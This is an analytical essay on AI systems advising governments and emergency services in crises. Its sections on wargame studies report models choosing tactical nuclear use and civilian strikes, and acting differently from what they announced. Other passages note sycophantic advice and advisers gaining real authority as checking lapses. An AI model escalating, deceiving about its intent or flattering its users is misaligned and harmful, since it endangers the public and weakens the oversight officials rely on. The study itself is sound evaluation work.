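In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system he called multiple advocacy, in which advisers with different views would argue them in front of the president, who would then decide. He listed ways advice can go wrong, including when a president depends on a single channel of information and when advisers settle their disagreements in private and then present a unanimous recommendation. The second problem is similar to the complaint about SAGE's minutes.

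George thought that having several advisers would work only if they had roughly comparable influence, competence, information, analytical staff and bargaining skill. Otherwise, the strongest would win. The president also had to take part and keep the debate fair, probably with help from an official who managed the process without pushing a policy, and there had to be enough time for a real debate.

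These conditions are hard to meet. In Britain, the Treasury had great influence but poor models, so its arguments with the scientists did little to test either side. The conditions also require time, which is often short in a crisis. SAGE could take two days to reach a consensus, but Israel's cabinet had only hours to act on its final warning.

After the war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted analysts to set out each major interpretation, estimate how likely it was and assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. The board explicitly rejected competitive analysis and greater use of dissenting opinions, because it did not want intelligence to become a debating contest between rival institutions.

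Suppose, for illustration, that analysts think there is an 80% chance that Soviet alarm is propaganda and a 20% chance that it is real. Ignoring real fear would do 100 units of harm, while taking propaganda seriously would do 5, perhaps through a cancelled exercise. The expected harm is then 20 units from ignoring the alarm (20% of 100) and 4 units from taking it seriously (80% of 5). Leaders should therefore act as if the alarm is real, but an assessment that gives only the most likely interpretation would encourage them to ignore it.

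A single adviser can produce this kind of analysis, but the analysis depends on the adviser thinking of the right interpretations. Israel's Intelligence Branch would probably have assigned a very low probability to a surprise attack.

### Do crises centralise authority?

Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin concluded in *Crisis Decision Making* (1993) that crises don't always push power towards a few people at the top. Authority may also move down to people on the spot or out to informal circles, and sometimes nobody decides at all. They were re-examining the claim that crises centralise power, which Driskell and Salas describe as one of the most frequently cited propositions in research on organisations. Multiple advocacy would be hard to sustain if crises always had that effect.

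During Able Archer, military officers, not the White House, exercised the crucial restraint. In the pandemic, Scotland and Wales set up scientific groups to adapt SAGE's advice to their own conditions. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the health department took over some of the public health agency's work in April 2020, and two senior advisers gained a great deal of control over what other ministers learned. The ministers kept their formal authority, but the advisers held much of the real authority. A local advisory group had to wait until one of the two returned from sick leave.

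*The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* suggests that influence can come from expertise as well as rank. It describes an experiment with 40 three-person teams, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member without power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as their most influential member when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. This is reassuring as long as people can tell whether an expert is competent, which is much harder when a crisis has few precedents.

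### When several advisers make the same mistake

Separate advisers may still repeat one another's judgements. Australia had its own intelligence assessment agency in the early 1980s, but The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?* argues that the agency merely repeated the American view that the Soviet Union was militarily superior. Readers of the agency's assessments might have taken the agreement between the two countries as confirmation.

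Israel suffered another surprise on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. By then the country had several bodies that assessed intelligence, and military intelligence had a unit whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. The army's inquiry later found that the army had wrongly assumed Hamas did not want a large-scale war. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, acknowledged failures of its own. The New York Times reported that an analyst had warned three months before the attack that Hamas's training matched an attack plan Israel had obtained, and that a colonel had dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

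The reforms of the 1970s were not enough, but it is less clear whether pluralism failed or was never fully put in place. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) notes that every Israeli public commission on this question since 1963 has made a lack of pluralism central to its conclusions. Yadin himself had wanted the head of military intelligence to remain first among equals, and a second opinion has little effect if everyone knows in advance whose opinion will prevail.

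### From human advisers to AI

The RYAN model is the closest precedent for an AI adviser, since it was a machine that advised leaders on the danger of war. It could not explain itself or consider a different premise, whereas a modern language model can do both, at least in words. A modern model can also write the best case that the other side is afraid in seconds, which would ease George's problem with time. But the same model would have written both sides. George preferred advocates who believed in their case to a devil's advocate playing a part, and a model that argues whichever side it is asked to is more like the devil's advocate.

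An AI adviser has no career to protect and no colleagues to please, so groupthink as Janis described it does not apply directly. But a language model's tendency to agree with its user could have a similar effect. Edmunds and his colleagues held back from recommending lockdowns because they were unsure what ministers would accept. A model might also hold back advice after reading a minister's previous messages.

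Human advisers also speak up without being asked. Scotland's Covid-19 advisory group did so eight times, and in June 1984 an American intelligence officer sent a memo about the war scare that reached the president despite the agencies' official view. Developers could build an AI adviser that raises alarms unprompted, but they would have to decide in advance what should trigger an alarm, as the KGB tried to do with its list of warning signs.

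Correcting bad advice by replacing the adviser may be no easier with a machine than with a person. Ze'ira had been in his post for only a year when war broke out, and had inherited the conception from his predecessors. After his dismissal, the Intelligence Branch still had to unlearn it. A ministry that switches to a newer model, or consults a second one, may likewise keep the faulty assumption if the developers used much the same training data. The result could be a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a source of error.

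## Which governments and emergency services already take advice from AI?

Several governments, armed forces and emergency services already consult AI, and the users range from Cabinet ministers to county emergency offices. Most public information about this use comes from official announcements, leaks and surveys of products for sale. Very few first-hand accounts describe an official using AI advice in a crisis, so it is easier to establish which systems exist than how much they influence decisions.

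### The Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, it would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. He wanted it to analyse the Cabinet's and boards' decisions immediately and give technical advice.

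On 2 September 2026, the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before the Cabinet, compare it with practice in other countries and recommend what to do. The system is also meant to work with ministers around the clock to follow up on earlier decisions. These functions put it on the adviser step.

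At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved an AI-supported process for issuing its decisions. The stated aims are speed and continuity of work "within a governed framework", but the announcement does not describe the steps, which makes the process harder to classify. It is an assistant if the AI drafts a text that ministers read and approve, but an acting system if some routine decisions can take effect without a minister reading them.

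The announcement does not name the model or its supplier, or explain how the new system relates to the one from 2025. It does not mention crises either, so it does not show whether ministers have used the system in one.

It is also unclear whether the 32 advisers share a model. Developers can create a "finance adviser" and an "environment adviser" by giving one model two sets of instructions. If all 32 were built this way, agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right, because their advice would come from the same model. The same problem could arise between levels of government. If a state electricity company's board approved a plan on the system's advice, and the Cabinet then asked the same system to assess the plan, the second opinion would add little.

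The advisers base their recommendations on approved inputs and sources. This should keep out unreliable material, but it gives whoever approves the sources some influence over every recommendation. It could also hinder the advisers in a crisis, when the first news of a flood or an attack may come from a source nobody has thought to approve.

### President Trump's questions to Grok

A leader can also take advice from AI without any official system. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), an article in TIME magazine, reported that President Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. According to *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok* (2026), a report by the news agency EFE published in La Verdad, Trump was in a private meeting with Musk at the White House, and many of his questions were about his presidency and his legacy. He also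 asked how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. The American military was attacking Venezuelan boats at the time.

Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. About a month later, on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Maduro in Caracas. Some Venezuelans did celebrate, so Trump was impressed with Grok.

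This account of the exchange relies on one person who was in the room. EFE notes that TIME did not report that Grok recommended capturing Maduro. The title of Tomazin (2026), *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, goes well beyond what TIME reported. Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026), which covers a demand by two House Democrats that the White House preserve its chatbot records, finds no evidence that Grok's answer determined or directly influenced the decision. Trump may already have made up his mind, or heard the same prediction from his intelligence agencies.

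Even so, Grok was an AI adviser in that meeting. The question was psychological, and one correct answer to such a question is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. Suppose a good adviser gets questions of this kind right 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60% of the time, since it isn't hard to guess that some people will celebrate the fall of an unpopular ruler. Someone who thinks Grok is equally likely to be good or mediocre should raise the probability that it is good from 50% to 60% after one correct answer.

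The reported question also covered only the first reaction. Tomazin points out that the aftermath was messier than the prediction suggested, and that by October Venezuelans still had not been able to vote in free and fair elections. An adviser giving integrated advice would also have asked what would happen after the celebrations. It is unclear whether Trump or Grok raised this.

### American military platforms

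In December 2025, the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, for use with sensitive but unclassified information.

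Use has grown quickly. At the start of Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them almost every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from another official.

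Most of this use has little to do with crises. A person familiar with how the military uses OpenAI's products told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. GenAI.mil is an assistant for such work. Staff have also used it to create 100,000 AI agents to help with their jobs, and some of these may take actions on a small scale.

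The platform could become more important in a crisis if the Pentagon puts leading models on its secret and top-secret networks too, as Mazol said it would. Staff use those networks to handle the information they would need to plan an operation. But Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, is worried about a shortage of computing capacity, which a crisis would presumably worsen because many people would use the platform at once.

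GenAI.mil offers models from three companies, so its users have several sources of advice. The department still runs the platform and chooses its models.

The Maven Smart System, which reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target, is closer to life-and-death decisions. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited by DefenseScoop. It is an adviser when it proposes targets and a person decides whether to strike. Its role may also be expanding beyond its original purpose, since a September headline in Defense One described Maven as becoming the Pentagon's "everything app".

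The military has also used general-purpose chatbots in operations. La Verdad reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said in June 2026 that the department had used a government version of Grok to support deploying forces and selecting targets during the war with Iran. This is stronger evidence than the account of Trump's meeting because it comes from an official speaking publicly about the department's own work. But "support" could mean anything from summarising reports to proposing which building to hit.

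The evidence about Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is less direct. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* cites American media reports that the US military used it in the operation to capture Maduro and in preparations for one against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This was before a dispute with Anthropic led the Pentagon to start phasing Claude out. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations thinks the military probably used it for fairly mundane tasks, such as analysing satellite images that people then interpreted.

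Other experts told Desmarais they were uneasy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was surprised that the military had deployed such unreliable models so suddenly. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, believes the military is still in a "trial phase" but is running its trials in live operations. She also said that outsiders find it hard to tell what is going on because an AI adviser, unlike a new kind of ammunition, operates entirely on a screen. Some cases come to light only when something goes wrong, as when officials reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report.

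### Products for emergency managers

Civil emergency services have many AI products to choose from. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, surveyed the American market. It divided emergency management into 45 task areas and found 1,179 relevant products from 717 companies, with at least nine products in every area.

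About 53% of the products are for responding to a disaster and 36% for recovering from one, but only 12% are for preparing. In this report's terms, most are separate tools. They cover a narrow part of a task, so an office would have to use several to do the whole job, and someone would have to put their results together. The researchers found a consistent shortage of products that help several organisations coordinate.

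Many of the products would also be fragile in a disaster. One in five needs another product to work, and most stop working without an internet connection. An office that combined five products from five different companies could still lose them all to a common-cause failure, such as a storm cutting its internet connection. About two-thirds of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical support.

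The survey covers products on sale, but the researchers did not observe which of them emergency services use or how well those products perform. They relied on public information and searched partly with language models, which favours companies with a strong online presence. From other evidence, they conclude that most state and local emergency offices are in the earliest stages of adopting AI and that the offices adopting it tend to be larger and better funded.

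A companion report, *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), helps explain the slow start. It draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, including emergency managers, public officials and researchers. The participants suggested 40 possible uses for AI, but many doubted that current models were accurate and reliable enough. They also worried about losing oversight and about how AI might affect human judgement. The group is small and not a representative sample, but many of its members know the work well.

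Emergency managers most often named public warnings, planning and operational coordination as the critical parts of their job. Coordination is one of the areas where RAND found too few products. The managers' most persistent difficulty was understanding a situation well enough to make decisions, and they saw combining information from many sources as one of the more promising uses of AI. They also hoped AI would take over paperwork such as grants and budgets.

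Thin staffing increases both the need for AI advice and the risk of relying on it. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. A small-town mayor could therefore have nobody to call at three in the morning. But an agency with one employee has little time to choose an AI product, connect it to the agency's data and check its output.

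### The AI Situation Room

One civil system, the "AI Situation Room" built by the humanitarian organisation iMMAP, is designed to produce a joined-up assessment of disasters and humanitarian crises. Its developers describe it in *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026). At its core is an AI agent called AISHA, which retrieves relevant documents before it answers so that it doesn't have to rely only on patterns from its training.

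AISHA first scans many kinds of sources, organises the evidence and checks items against one another. It then produces several interpretations of the situation, each with a level of confidence and a list of the assumptions behind it. Human analysts review the work at critical stages.

This is close to what the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted from American analysts after the war scare of 1983. It also deals with the problem of the averaged forecast in the dam example, because an official can see that the interpretations differ. But one agent produces all the interpretations, so they may all miss the same thing.

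Pizzini and colleagues say that iMMAP has piloted the system in disasters and other crises, where it supported rapid analysis and discussions about which operations to prioritise. They report that it reduced analysts' mental load and made their judgements easier to trace. They give no figures, do not name the crises and do not compare the system with analysts working without it. They also developed the system, so the pilots are better evidence that it can run in a crisis than that it improves decisions.

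### How close are these systems to a general AI adviser?

No public evidence shows that any of these systems works as a general AI adviser in a crisis.

| System | Step | Reported use in a crisis or conflict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Adviser | None in the announcement | Any sign that it can handle urgent events |
| Grok in Trump's meeting | Assistant or adviser | A question weeks before a military operation | An official role, and checks on its answers |
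| GenAI.mil | Assistant, with some agents | Mostly office work | Access to secret information |
| Maven | Adviser | War with Iran | Advice on whether the strikes serve a wider strategy |
| Products in the RAND survey | Mostly narrow tools | Not observed | Coordination between organisations |
| AI Situation Room | Assistant or adviser | Pilots | Independent evidence of better decisions |

The Cabinet AI Advisor is closest to a crisis adviser in its official position, since it covers all government business and reports to ministers. But it judges the economic and social effects of a new law over several weeks, which is quite different from judging an attack within an hour. The AI Situation Room is closer in purpose, though its users are mainly analysts.

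Ordinary chatbots come closest to a general AI adviser in the range of questions they can take. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini will all answer questions about flood levels, public panic and an enemy's next move without being redesigned for a crisis. More than 40% of the products in the RAND survey were also general-purpose software with no features specific to emergency management. A government could therefore end up with a general AI adviser without deciding to adopt one, because officials put more and more of their questions to the same chatbot. Jensen and colleagues still consider it an open research question whether language models can support emergency management effectively.

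## How good is the advice of current AI systems in a crisis?

Good advice has to be accurate, but in a crisis officials rarely learn in time whether it was. They therefore also need the adviser's stated confidence to match how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen. The advice should also stay the same when someone rewords the question or asks it twice. Because many crises involve an opponent or a frightened public, the adviser also has to predict what other people will do.

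Researchers have tested all of these qualities, though mostly outside real crises. The best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as professionals. Their advice is much less reliable in simulated military confrontations, and those results are harder to interpret.

### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters. Both give probabilities for events that will soon be settled, so the scores reflect both their accuracy and how well their confidence matches the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. This is a statistical tie, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025,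 the professionals had led by 20 points.

The ten best bots are a select group. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot. A government that bought an average forecasting product would get noticeably worse forecasts than those of the ten best bots.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion but is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects its conclusion. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits its own evidence from client work is a small sample. It also cited the professionals' large lead over AI on Metaculus, which the latest results no longer support. But its point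 that Metaculus questions are all short-term is still valid.

For crisis managers, speed may matter as much as accuracy. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecast is available almost at once. A small-town mayor with a failing dam could not hire such a team.

But the mayor mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how many people will leave if the town orders an evacuation tonight. A typical Metaculus question in the spring was unconditional, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI has improved since then but still trails the top superforecasters. They would not guess whether it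 is better or worse than the average smart person.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Officials order evacuations when a flood looks dangerous, so more people may die in floods with an evacuation order than in floods without one. A system could correctly forecast more deaths if there is an order, and a careless reader might conclude that the order causes them. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real flood.

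### Tools for disasters

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies of AI in disasters, many of which report benefits. In simulated disasters, a command platform that used drones to build three-dimensional maps cut delays in decision-making by 25%. An augmented-reality system that helps rescuers locate people through walls cut search time by 15%. DisasterResponseGPT, a language model supplied with official response guidelines, wrote plans within seconds for people to check.

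Most of these results concern narrow tasks, and the reported accuracy ranges from 99% for detecting wildfires to at best 73% for classifying disaster videos from YouTube. DisasterResponseGPT's speed is useful only if its plans are good, and the review reports no test of whether they worked better than plans written by people.

One system in the review, AIDR, helped with a real disaster. After an earthquake in Pakistan, it combined volunteers' labels with machine learning to sort Twitter posts. Its score of 80% means that, given one post that belonged in a category and one that did not, it would rank the one that belonged higher four times out of five. Such sorting helps an overwhelmed emergency office, but it falls short of advice on what to do.

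Domfeh and Dancy found that researchers had tested many systems in narrow settings and on particular types of disaster, which makes it hard to know whether the systems would work elsewhere. It is also unclear how well stressed and overloaded people can use an AI system's explanations. In *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, Shams reviewed 27 works and found them mostly conceptual or based on simulations, with little validation in real emergencies. Few considered several disasters at once or a breakdown in communications, when an emergency manager would need the most help.

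There is little field evidence, and iMMAP's pilots of the AI Situation Room had no comparison group. A trial that gave an AI adviser to some emergency offices but not to similar ones would be more informative than another prototype.

### Judging an opponent

Strategic advice is harder to test because governments cannot stage a nuclear crisis to see how an adviser performs, so researchers use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

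Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident. Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
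| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves, but the percentages include them. Each model therefore has 14 appearances, and a single game moves a percentage by seven points. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times after an accident escalated a less extreme choice, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

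The models were fairly good at predicting one another in the open-ended games. Payne scored actions on a scale where the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

Under a deadline, some forecasts failed badly. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then on the next turn chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

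This is a serious weakness in a crisis adviser, since crises are urgent. GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's scale was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, so a test without time pressure would have made it look passive. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. In either case, an adviser like this could fail to suggest a concession when a leader most needs one. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

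The games also show why admitting doubt is not enough. On one turn, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, but it still escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike.

An earlier experiment found that AI models' choices can also get worse as a crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall's measure of expected civilian harm rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

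### The same question asked again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nuclear policy. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation. The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each model five times and shuffled the options each time, whereas an official who gets a recommendation from a chatbot will rarely repeat the question that often. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

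All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek gave such mixed recommendations on 42% of prompts and Gemini on 13%.

Even a fairly consistent model could give five matching answers on only 43% of prompts. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match on about 44% of prompts, and at least four would match on about 84%. In the experiment, however, at least four matched on only 67%. Consistency therefore varies, with some models answering some questions almost the same way every time while other answers are much closer to random. A user who asks once cannot tell which kind of answer they received.

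Consistent advice is not necessarily restrained either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers. Every model recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use.

The models' advice depended heavily on which country was making the decision. They recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of longer answers, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

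The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

Some of the same researchers had earlier worked on a broader test at CSIS, a think tank in Washington. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes the test, which used 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. The models generally preferred cooperation, but some leaned markedly towards escalation in a crisis. All of them were more likely to advise the United States, Britain or France to escalate than to give Russia or China the same advice.

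This seems to conflict with the newer benchmark, in which models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States. Both results could be right, since a model might readily recommend conventional force to a country that has little need for nuclear threats. But the two studies also used different models and scenarios, so a government that corrected its system for the bias in the first study could be correcting for a bias that no longer exists.

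The language of the prompt can matter even more than the country. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nation in the last round of a board game. The nation had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, so a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that the nation's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent tested three scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, running each combination 30 times.

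In one scenario, the model's side was already certain to win, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Some of the models still recommended it, depending on the language:

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

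No language was reliably safer for every model. Prompting in French stopped Claude Sonnet from launching at all but made Gemini Pro launch every time. Staff at an international headquarters could therefore get opposite recommendations from the same model if they asked in different languages.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the language of the model's reasoning matters more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt and told to write out its analysis in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs. When Touchent told it to write the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate fell to 37%. Without either instruction, the rate was 40%, so asking a model to write out its reasoning does not necessarily make it more cautious.

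### Can users make the advice more cautious?

Some escalation is easy to prevent, at least in a game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored each country's actions from slightly below zero for peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran each version of the game ten times.

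Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%, and no country used nuclear weapons. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

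Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is limited evidence for that conclusion, although they chose it because its limited safety training should make it harder to control. Their scores also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well, even though few governments would want advice that led to this.

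A low temperature also makes a model repeat its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right, which hides how close the model came to giving a different one. An office could instead ask the question several times at a higher temperature and show the official the range of answers. If three answers recommended a blockade and two recommended an air strike, the official would at least know that the advice was shaky.

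### What the simulations can show

Three of these experiments tested GPT-5.2, and their results differed widely. In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons about one time in six when the game was open-ended and every time when there was a deadline. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of escalation answers. In Touchent's board game, it recommended a launch at least 93% of the time in every scenario and language.

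How often the model recommends nuclear weapons depends on the situation it is given, so none of these figures is its true rate. The board game offered certain victory without retaliation, the deadlines offered a last chance to avoid defeat, and the benchmark had no game to win. A ministry that wants to know how a model would advise it has to test the model on questions close to the ones it will ask, with the same instructions and documents.

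Playing a leader also differs from advising one. In Payne's games, the model's choice took effect immediately. A real leader can reject a recommendation, ask for alternatives or call another government. Touchent's experiment and the benchmark did use the models as advisers, but the models answered only once and had to pick from a list.

Limiting models to a list of options can make their advice look cruder. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In those 40, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. But for most of them, at least one of the two reviewers matched the proposal to the option the model had chosen most often before.

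The models' high rate of escalation doesn't show that people would do better. Kennedy's advisers proposed an air strike and an invasion. The benchmark doesn't compare the models with people, partly because experts disagree so much that the researchers would have needed a large and varied group. The researchers cite an earlier wargame about a US-China conflict, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That result is a warning sign, but the wargame tested older models.

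Results of this kind go out of date quickly. On Metaculus, professional forecasters' lead over AI systems shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. Strategic advice may have improved as fast, but there is some reason to doubt it. Developers can measure and correct mistakes in forecasts of ordinary events because those forecasts soon turn out right or wrong, but nuclear crises are too rare for developers to do the same with advice about them.

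### Why better advice can make errors harder to catch

Suppose an AI adviser gives an official 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong. The official has learned to distrust the adviser, so he checks every recommendation and catches 16 of the errors. Four get through. A newer adviser gets five out of 100 wrong, but the official now skips most of the checking and catches only one. Four errors still get through, even though the newer adviser made a quarter as many mistakes.

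If the official had kept checking as carefully as before, only one error would have got through. Reduced checking can therefore cancel out a real improvement in the advice. The remaining errors may also be more harmful than the old ones if they occur mainly in unusual situations.

An adviser's overall record can hide poor performance in a crisis. An adviser that got 98% of 1,000 routine questions right, but only 60% of ten crisis questions, would be right almost 98% of the time overall. An official who knew only that figure would trust the adviser far too much in a crisis. GPT-5.2's opponents in Payne's games made a similar mistake when they relied on its long record of restraint.

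More time to think helps people reject bad advice. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. This improved the joint accuracy of people and AI in their experiments, but it depends on the AI's stated confidence being reliable, because people have the least time to notice an error when the AI is confident and wrong.

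## How can an adviser with no formal power come to control decisions?

An official who no longer checks an adviser's recommendations has let the adviser decide, even though the official can still reject any of them. Nobody has to change a law or sign an order for this to happen. Two economists have built a simple model of how the right to decide can become separate from actual influence, and it helps explain why a crisis increases that separation.

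### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997) observe in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that top executives in large organisations often approve whatever a division proposes, because the division knows its own business better than they do. The division then has real authority, even though the executives hold formal authority.

In the model, a leader has the right to decide and an adviser can only recommend. At first, all the options look alike to both of them. The leader finds out what each option would do with probability E, and the adviser independently does so with probability e. If the leader finds out, she chooses her own favourite, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser finds out, she accepts the recommendation. The adviser therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that only the adviser finds out.

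Suppose the adviser learns the facts 90% of the time, so e is 0.9. In calm conditions the leader has time to read and ask questions, and E is 0.6. In a crisis, E falls to 0.1.

| | Leader knows the facts and decides | Leader follows the adviser | Neither knows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Crisis | 10% | 81% | 9% |

The adviser's share more than doubles solely because the leader has less time to learn. The adviser is no more capable than before, and the leader has the same formal authority.

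These figures depend on three assumptions. Each person learns either everything or nothing. Some options are bad enough that an uninformed leader would rather do nothing than pick at random. The adviser's favourite option must be good for the leader on average, or she would have no reason to accept it. Aghion and Tirole measure how good it is for her with a number they call congruence. If the leader's best option is worth 100 points to her and congruence is 0.8, the adviser's favourite is worth 80 points to her on average.

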